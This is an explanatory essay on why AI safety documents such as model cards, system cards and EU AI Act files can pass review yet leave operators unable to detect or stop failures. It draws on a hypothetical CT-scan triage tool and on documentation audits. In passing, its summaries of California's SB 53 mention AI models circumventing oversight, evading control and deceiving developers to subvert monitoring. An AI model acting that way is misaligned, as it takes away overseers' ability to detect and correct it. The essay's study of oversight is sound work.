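# Why safety documentation that passes review can still fail operational oversight

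## What are the safety documents, and what does operational oversight require?

Safety documentation is the builder's written account of what an AI system is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to go wrong. Company boards, auditors, certifying bodies and regulators read it and accept or reject it. Operational oversight happens later and elsewhere, when people watch the system as it runs and override, stop or reverse it before it does harm. Approval of the documentation is weaker evidence than it seems that somebody could step in if the system failed, as a made-up case can show.

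Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads CT scans of the head and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The hospital has a complete file on the tool, with test results, known limits, instructions and a certificate. Then it replaces a scanner, and the tool starts to miss bleeds on images from the new machine. The radiologist on the night shift can't tell from her screen which scans the tool has misread, so an urgent patient waits at the bottom of the list. Even if she notices the problem after the second miss, only the vendor can switch the tool off, and its support line doesn't open until eight. The tool is also reordering worklists at three other sites. The whole file could be accurate in either case, and it may even name the scanners on which the vendor tested the tool.

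### The documents

Model cards came out of research on classifiers that worked worse for some groups of people than for others. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of what the model is, what it is for, which uses fall outside its scope, what data it was tested on, and how the results differ between groups and conditions. One of their worked examples is a card for a smile detector. The card recommends the detector for light uses such as finding smiling photographs and rules it out for judging emotion. Someone choosing a model could also act on the card's test figures, which show that when the detector labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than it is for other groups.

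Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership, from software developers and companies choosing a model to policymakers and the people a model affects. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' honesty, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) alongside it. None of their suggested prompts covers how a person would notice the model failing in use, or how that person would stop it. This is a minor omission in a document about a model, since both depend on where someone installs it.

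Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024) use "system card" for a documentation template that covers a whole system, including its components, its interfaces and the setting in which it operates. In *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, they reviewed 39 studies that each proposed a template. Only 19% of the templates were system cards; most covered datasets or single models. Across all the templates, developers made up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%. These figures describe templates that researchers published between 2018 and 2023, which may differ from what companies later wrote. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models now use "system card" for a longer report, published at release, that covers a model's evaluations, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it.

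A conformity file is the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to draw up before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must give national authorities and notified bodies (outside certifiers that the Act recognises) the information they need to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including the system's design, its training data where relevant, signed and dated test reports, foreseeable sources of risk and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file must also include the provider's own assessment of which human oversight measures the system needs.

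These duties do not bind anyone yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. According to an annotated text of *Article 13*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI tied to products that other EU safety law already covers.

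The authorities are the main readers of the conformity file. For the organisation that uses the system, the Act prescribes a narrower document, the instructions for use, which explain the system's intended purpose and how to use it properly. The provider includes them in the conformity file and supplies them with the system. The Act, as reproduced in *Article 13* on the legal-text website RGPD, requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to the people who receive them. That is a demanding standard for a few pages about a complicated product, which are hard to make both complete and concise.

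Unlike these other documents, a safety case is an argument. The developer claims that a system is safe enough for a stated use and gives the reasoning and evidence for that claim, so that a reviewer can challenge it before the system goes into use. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, apply this to human supervision. They say a developer who relies on people to catch failures should have to argue, in a safety case or a shorter explanation in the model card, that the supervision is sufficient for the particular risk. In their view, stating that there is a human in the loop does not show this. A gap in an argument is easier to see than a gap in a description, but the reviewer is still judging a text.

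### The people

These documents involve four roles. The provider builds the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The reviewer accepts or rejects the documentation, and may be an internal board, an auditor, a notified body or a regulator. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as the hospital does. The operator is the person who watches or runs the system and is expected to step in.

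In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others along the supply chain. The radiologist on the night shift is an employee, so she would not be an operator in the legal sense, even though she is the only person in the building operating the system in the everyday sense.

One organisation can fill several roles. A laboratory that runs its own model internally is both provider and deployer, and if its own board signs off the safety report, it is also the reviewer. In the hospital case, the roles fall to different people who may never meet. The vendor's engineers know the tool best but are asleep when it fails. The reviewer read the file months earlier. The radiologist may never have opened the file, and she knows about the tool from her training, her screen and whatever the hospital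 passed on.

### What overseeing a system involves

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the operator's job as a control loop, like the kind engineers use for a thermostat. The operator monitors the system, interprets the signs, assesses the risk, decides whether and how to respond, and then intervenes. The intervention changes the situation, so the operator must monitor the system again.

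Gaube and colleagues illustrate oversight with a tool for reading head scans. A radiologist spots a false negative, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects the report. Other people go through the same steps more slowly. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, a committee may restrict the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's part real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, which addresses the tool's performance over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

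The difference in pace matters for the hospital with the new scanner because a fall in accuracy may only become clear over a month of scans. The people who review the whole month may therefore find the fault too late to help those patients, while the person who could still help tonight's patient has the weakest evidence of it.

Monitoring works only if a sign of the problem exists and reaches the overseer in time, and she notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action is available and won't cause greater losses than the organisation can bear. Oversight fails if any of these conditions is missing, which is one reason a general assurance that "staff monitor the system" is so uninformative.

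Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a written procedure cannot show on its own that oversight is effective, but they still think procedures are worth writing down. They drew up a template for describing who oversees a system, with what tools and what authority, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other, which could be fixed before the system caused any trouble. The benefit came from thinking through the arrangement, so an organisation that filled in the same template only to satisfy a reviewer might not get it.

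### Oversight and control

The loop combines control and oversight, which Manheim and Homewood want to keep separate. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, such as a programmed limit on what the system may do or a procedure for a person to shut it down. They use "oversight" for activities that either come after the event or belong to policy and governance. These activities are meant to detect failures, correct them, and give organisations a reason to avoid future ones.

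Oversight can be useful even when it comes too late to prevent a harm. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can often reverse it, and accident reports can warn other firms even though they come too late for the victims. But to prevent harm, overseers must also be able to intervene. As Manheim and Homewood put it, "preventative oversight ultimately requires control." An alarm that flags strange behaviour is preventive only if someone can then act on it, and a test before release that uncovers a dangerous flaw protects nobody until the developer fixes the flaw or restricts the system.

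Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, and operational oversight requires both monitoring a system and being able to stop it. The distinction is useful because a hospital can have one without the other. It could describe its monitoring in detail, with dashboards, monthly reviews and named staff, and have no control over a tool that only the vendor can switch off. Or it could have a way to switch the tool off but no way to tell when it should. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight.

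The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can regard the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood accept either description if the managers state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

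### Four conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking. Someone who can only observe has no causal power, and neither does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. An overseer may also lack causal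 power if the chance to override lasts only a split second.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide what to do. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but does not need perfect knowledge. The radiologist in the first version of the hospital story has causal power over her worklist, because she could read it in a different order, but she does not know that she should do so tonight.

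Self-control is the ability to settle on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, and whoever designed the job is at fault.

Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four, means that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Malice is the extreme case, but ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common. A personnel manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the top-ranked candidates has a reason to leave the rankings alone. An overseer who has to file a report after every override has a reason not to override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out people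 with bad or conflicting motives, and suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns how people saw their own role, so it does not establish that those with a choice would catch more failures.

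The "if and only if" is arguably nearly true by definition, because whenever an overseer misses a failure, somebody can say afterwards that the overseer's knowledge was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues admit that terms such as "sufficient" are vague, but defend the vagueness because different settings require different amounts, and they leave open how much is enough. The conditions seem most useful as a list of separate ways oversight can fail, which an organisation can check before anything has gone wrong. They also go slightly further than Article 14 of the AI Act, the provision on human oversight, which has little that corresponds to fitting intentions.

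The hospital's file can supply only part of what the listed conditions require. The vendor's test results can add to the radiologist's knowledge if they reach her, but she cannot learn from them whether tonight's scan is one of the tool's misses. Even if the file describes how to shut the tool down, the shutdown may still depend on a support line that doesn't open until eight. The file can also name an overseer for every shift and describe them as trained and attentive, but it cannot ensure that they are.

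## What does a reviewer establish by approving a safety document?

An outsider can infer from an approval only what the reviewer had to check. Some legal duties require a company to write a document and publish it or keep it on file. Others require the content to be accurate, complete and compliant with the law. A few require that the alarm, override or staffing arrangement in the document work when somebody needs it. If the hospital's file names a radiologist for every night shift, a reviewer can confirm that the file exists and judge whether one radiologist seems enough. Somebody has to observe the hospital at work to learn whether the radiologist notices a missed bleed.

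Under current laws, reviewers mostly check whether a safety document exists and is adequate. Some authorities could also use their testing and inspection powers to assess performance in use, but they are rarely required to do so before a system starts operating.

### Who reviews a high-risk system

In the EU the reviewer is often the provider itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out different routes for different types of system. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and sorting emergency calls, the provider uses "internal control", without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. For AI in products that other EU safety law covers,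 the provider follows the procedure in that law, which may involve an outside assessor. The hospital's scan reader would probably take this route, as a medical device.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the steps of internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation. A diligent provider may have tested the system extensively, but the review consists of the company reading its own documentation, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

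Internal control still has some value because the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to more Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have capacity for more work.

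Besides reading the documentation, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the training and test data and, when other means have failed, to the trained model. After approval, it periodically audits the provider's quality management and may test the system again. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III uses and five for products, unless it reassesses the system and extends them. The 2026 amendment added the quality management checks and periodic audits to the procedure for products such as medical devices.

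All of these powers apply to the system and the company that makes it. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system, which don't include the radiologist's reading room.

### What the file has to show about oversight

Under Article 11, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Human oversight is one of those requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively while the systems are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

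- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, one in which stopping causes no new harm.

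A careful reviewer could use this list to catch one of the hospital's problems. Only the vendor can switch the tool off, and only after eight in the morning, which is hard to reconcile with item (e). The vendor might reply that the radiologist can ignore the tool's ranking and read the scans in order of arrival, which satisfies item (d), and that a stop button would be disproportionate. The list's wording allows that argument, so the result depends on the reviewer.

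The misread scans from the new machine are harder to find in a file. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy that the deployer can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, what input data the system needs. The vendor may therefore have written, correctly, that it tested the tool only on certain scanners, and the reviewer would be right to accept this. But accepting it would not establish whether a radiologist who has read the warning can pick out a misread scan.

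There is a good argument that the Act already requires providers to investigate that question. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. The provider must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds for these tests in advance. Annex IV, which lists the file's contents, calls for the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements". A strict reviewer could combine these provisions and ask for numbers, such as how many errors radiologists found when the vendor hid 50 known errors in a worklist.

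A lenient reviewer could accept the provider's own assessment of oversight, which Annex IV calls for and which might be only a few well-reasoned pages. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A draft European standard on human oversight may eventually narrow that range. Until that range narrows, two reviewers could approve files backed by very different evidence and both say they had applied Article 14.

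### The provider's half and the deployer's half

Two parties are responsible for oversight under the Act, and the provider acts first. According to Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before sale. Where appropriate, these should include built-in constraints that the system cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must then assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system based on them, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when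 staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

Under these duties, the hospital would have to consider whether the new scanner's images are suitable, because it decides which scanner feeds the tool. The vendor probably wouldn't have to repeat its conformity assessment. That duty arises from a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the AI system itself, and replacing a scanner changes the system's surroundings. The certificate could therefore remain valid even though neither the vendor nor the certifier had tested the tool on images from the new scanner.

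The division of labour is sensible up to a point, because a vendor can't choose a hospital's night staff, a hospital can't redesign the vendor's screen, and no certifier could visit every ward that buys a certified product. But each side has to make assumptions about the other. Article 9 requires the provider to take into account the knowledge and training it can expect of a deployer and the "presumable context" of use. It also limits the provider's risk management to risks that better design or adequate technical information could reasonably reduce, which excludes night-time staff shortages at a hospital. The deployer is free to organise its own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

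Suppose the vendor designed its alerts for a department with two radiologists on duty, but the hospital has one. The vendor's file and the hospital's rota may each look reasonable, so someone has to look at both to find the fault.

None of the articles discussed here requires anybody to do that before the system goes into use. The closest duty applies afterwards. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, including those on oversight. But how much the provider can see depends partly on what its customers report, and a hospital can't report missed bleeds it hasn't noticed.

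Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale, could examine both halves. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and data sets, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. It also extends their general powers, which include on-site inspection, to deployers. An inspector could sit beside the radiologist for a night and watch how she uses the tool. These articles permit such a visit but don't schedule one, and many inspections would probably follow a complaint or an incident. After a serious incident, when at least one intervention has already come too late, the provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if somebody has died, and must then investigate.

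The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the logs must identify them. An inspector can later confirm from the logs that two people signed off, but not how carefully the second one checked. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

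The high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect, so how strictly reviewers will apply them is unknown. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the start by 16 months for Annex III uses, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The deployer's duties follow the same timetable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms. The Commission was originally due to issue a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The amendment instead requires it to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows. That leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use the template before the requirements apply.

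### What American states require of frontier developers

State laws on the most capable general-purpose models rely on companies to publish safety documents. In California, no official has to approve a safety report before a company releases its model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. With each new model,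 the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, either in a transparency report or in a system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades control. A tool that missed one patient's bleed would fall far outside this definition.

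SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but gives few criteria for judging whether a safeguard is adequate. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. It must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to hire any. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Someone reading a Californian system card can therefore infer that the company has taken a legal risk if it lied, but not that the state found the safeguards sufficient.

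Some of the law does cover how safeguards perform in use. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and a breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework promises that staff will review every serious alert within an hour, failing to do so is a violation, whereas a company that promised only "appropriate monitoring" runs less risk of one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. Employees who work on such incidents may well be the first to know that a monitor in the system card doesn't work, and the law protects them when they report a serious danger or a violation.

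New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill lacked specificity, and that amendments brought it into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, requires much the same framework and transparency report as California's law. However, developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California only requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a repeated violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

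New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one, but the Act lists only names, addresses, major owners and contact details as the statement's contents. The office can ask for more information and the Act provides for rulemaking, so the filing could become more demanding.

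Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer broke a promise by comparing its framework with its internal records, but would have to test the developer's monitoring to discover that it misses dangerous behaviour even though the developer kept its promise.

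## What do audits of the documents find?

Researchers have audited thousands of model cards, system cards and product pages, mostly by checking them against a list of topics that such documents should cover. Developers write a good deal about how they built and tested a model, less about its limits, and least about how anyone would supervise it in use. Stop controls for AI agents are a partial exception. Researchers rarely check whether a deployer could act on what the developers wrote.

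### Model cards

The largest count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers 74,970 model repositories as of October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than half the repositories, 32,111, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keyword searches to identify each card's sections. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

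Even a card with a limitations section may not help much. Among the top 100, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a hospital work out which scans a model will misread.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found model cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. Of the 926 cards in English, 231 had at least 1,000 words of description. Toma and colleagues also had a language model write cards for 48 models, using the models' papers and repository files. Just over half of these cards were entirely correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor.

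Generating model cards automatically could help developers who would otherwise publish nothing, but a full card may then become poor evidence that anybody thought hard about the model. Liang and colleagues found that by 2022, about 85% of the environmental impact sections already seemed to come straight from automated model-building tools.

Keyword searches can't distinguish a careful section from a single vague sentence, so Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (*AI Transparency Atlas*, 2025) also graded depth of coverage. They found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to compare two models by looking up the same heading. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while roughly 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

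Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, three language models judged whether the developer had covered it in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out, and the majority decided. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost the most points for missing information about deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200.

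Mamirov and colleagues used Annex IV of the EU AI Act as a baseline, but their scoring table has no row for the oversight assessment or monitoring plan that Annex IV calls for. The closest row is "risk mitigation", worth 4% of the total, so a developer could score very well without explaining how anyone would notice a failure or stop the system.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten model cards against 43 requirements, which they drew mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the model's data, training or test results. None explained how a person could override the model's predictions, how the developer would keep checking its accuracy, or how anyone would log users' interactions with it.

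Ten cards is a small sample, and the developer of a downloadable model can't know what override button a customer will build. The missing information about accuracy is harder to excuse, because a developer can at least say whether it keeps testing a model after release. Four of the five praised cards still recommended ways for users to reduce risk. Some of this advice was to do further risk assessments, which is honest but leaves the work to the deployer.

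### Scores for whole companies

The best-known comparison of companies is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth a point. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every item and agreed 89% of the time.

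The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since Wan and colleagues made some indicators stricter and left only nine unchanged. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

xAI was also one of the companies that scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*. The two teams may have looked at different xAI models, but a likelier explanation for most of the gap is that they asked different questions. Wan and colleagues give a third of their points to the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power, whereas Mamirov and colleagues give nearly half of theirs to safety tests and dangerous capabilities. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell which of these a company has disclosed.

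Neither total is very informative about operational oversight. The Stanford-led index has seven indicators on monitoring after release, covering areas such as bug bounties, incident reports and user feedback. These would help a hospital report a fault it had found, but not find one. Another indicator, "oversight mechanism", covers whether some body reviews the model *before* deployment.

For some indicators, a company can also earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. This is a sensible way to measure candour, but a deployer who needs the information still doesn't have it. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw and responded to their first results. The public probably learned something from this, but no company had to change a model or a safeguard to gain those points.

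### Agents in use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to an operator's questions. It covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating customer records with little supervision. The researchers used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers to record 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and social impact.

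Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning. Six more showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor an individual task.

Stop controls were better documented. Developers described a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. The researchers found no documented way to stop four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) while they were acting on their own. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A firm might then have to halt its invoicing to stop an agent from sending customers the wrong emails, which gives the person in charge a reason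 to hesitate. Users of two of the five browser agents couldn't easily intervene until the task had finished.

Safety testing was the weakest area. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card about the agent itself. For the rest, a deployer had at best documentation of the underlying model, which can't show what happens once that model has tools, memory and permission to act.

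HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents that work on their internal records, has these gaps despite documentation that could reassure a purchasing department. HubSpot lists security and privacy certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, though it doesn't publish the methods or results. By default, actions need a person's approval, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Breeze is also one of the four products with no documented stop control.

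IBM, which holds the record transparency score, also makes one of those four products. The score was for disclosures about Granite, its language model, while the missing stop control concerns watsonx, its agent platform, so both findings could be correct. The score is not evidence that IBM's agents are easy to supervise, and the index does not present it as such.

A control may exist even if the audit has no entry for it. A product may have an obvious stop button that nobody documented, and only four companies gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries. Products have also probably changed since 2025. But a deployer can't train staff to use a control it doesn't know about, so the gap in the documents matters even where the control exists.

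### A claim without a warrant

Developers can also cover a topic without giving readers much reason to believe the conclusion. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues looked for such cases in OpenAI's roughly 60-page system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. Two annotators listed OpenAI's claims about what the model could do and which threats the company had reduced. They then inferred from each claim what GPT-5 was supposed to do and settled the final list with a third expert, ending up with 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

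The method builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim needs both evidence and a warrant, a reason why the evidence supports the claim. One of the 22 requirements is "GPT-5 shall be fair". The only claim supporting it is that OpenAI reports GPT-5's results on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social biases.

To get from that score to the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, a reader needs to know what OpenAI means by fairness, which groups it has in mind and what score would be good enough. The reader also needs some reason to think that answers to BBQ's questions predict how the model behaves in other tasks. According to Khuu and colleagues, OpenAI doesn't define fairness in the card or say what dimensions it covers. It names the benchmark and gives the raw results.

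Suppose a recruitment firm wants to use GPT-5 to summarise job applications. The model's BBQ score doesn't show whether it will describe equally qualified men and women in the same terms, so the firm would have to test that itself. If the firm recruits in Seoul, BBQ may also miss biases specific to Korean culture. Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that the benchmark needed additional questions to capture them.

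OpenAI can reasonably object that the researchers wrote "GPT-5 shall be fair", and OpenAI may have meant only to report a test result. But readers of a safety document will probably draw some conclusion from a bias score, and OpenAI didn't tell them how much they could conclude from it.

Khuu and colleagues recommend drawing the argument as a diagram, but this only partly solves the problem. Their fairness diagram connects the BBQ result to a strategy, "benchmarking model biases", and the strategy to the conclusion. Every box is filled in, so the diagram counts as complete even though nobody has explained why this benchmark is enough. The diagram does make it easy to see how little supports the conclusion.

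Support for the other requirements was uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities, which is understandable because a failure there could kill many people. Only three claims supported the requirement that GPT-5 "be subject to continuous monitoring". Khuu and colleagues studied one card in depth, so these proportions may not hold for other developers.

### Whether readers can use the documents

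Only one of these teams describes watching people at work. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, observed daily work to find out where documentation fails and what information people need to make decisions. They used what they saw to design a new template, not to measure how well deployers acted on what they read. Two teams also tested how people responded to better documentation.

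Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models with unchanged documentation as a control group. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately. Better cards may attract users, but the experiment couldn't show whether those users chose a more suitable model or used it more safely.

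Yang and colleagues asked 23 volunteers from industry and universities, who had experience of using or developing language models, to compare existing documentation with a reorganised version. The documentation covered three models, one of them medical. The volunteers found the new version better for understanding a task quickly in 58 of 62 answers, and said they would rather consult it in 61 of 63. Yang and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and they didn't time the readers or randomise the order of the versions. Readers can also prefer a document without making better decisions from it.

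People who write documentation templates do consult users, but mostly those who help produce the documentation. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier templates fail to cover a system's whole life, including monitoring after sale, and offer new ones designed for the AI Act. They revised these with developers, platform engineers, legal experts, managers and non-technical product specialists. This group is well suited to producing a compliant file, but it includes no one who oversees a system in daily use, like the radiologist on the night shift.

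Even finding the information can be difficult. When Wan and colleagues compiled reports on six companies, they also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the human team found information the agent had missed on eight. The team were specialists who spent weeks on the work, so a deployer with an afternoon to choose a product would probably overlook much more.

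### The fields that operators need

Some fields are more useful to operators than others, because an operator has to know where the system is likely to fail, see what it is doing and be able to intervene. The audits don't rank the fields on this basis.

| What the operator needs to know | How often developers documented it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's known limits | 17% of 32,111 model cards; 39% for the 100 most downloaded models | Liang and colleagues |
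| How developers keep checking accuracy | 0 of 10 model cards | Puhlfürß and colleagues |
| How a person can override the output | 0 of 10 model cards | Puhlfürß and colleagues |
| What an agent is doing, in detail | 10 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| How to pause or stop an agent | 20 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| How an agent did in the developer's own safety tests | 5 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |

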